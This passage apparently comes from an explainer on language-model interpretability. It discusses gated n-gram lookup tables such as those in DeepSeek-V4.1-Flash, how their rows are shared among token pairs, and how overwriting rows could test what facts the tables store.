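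In examples that Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". They chose the clearest of the eight gates at each token, and some of the others had no pattern they could interpret.

The design is already used at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its tables, which also cover groups of four tokens. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies this model and a Qwen model with similar tables.

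An explicit table makes the address of a fact readable, but not necessarily its contents. The row for "Michael Jordan" is a list of learned numbers, and later layers still have to get "basketball" out of it. Different token pairs also share rows. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs, so a table with 16 million rows, about the size in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has about 600 possible pairs per row, though most of them never occur in real text. A later mention of "Jordan" alone would lead to different rows. To test how much of a fact the table holds, researchers could overwrite the rows for one name and check which answers change, both for that person and for others.
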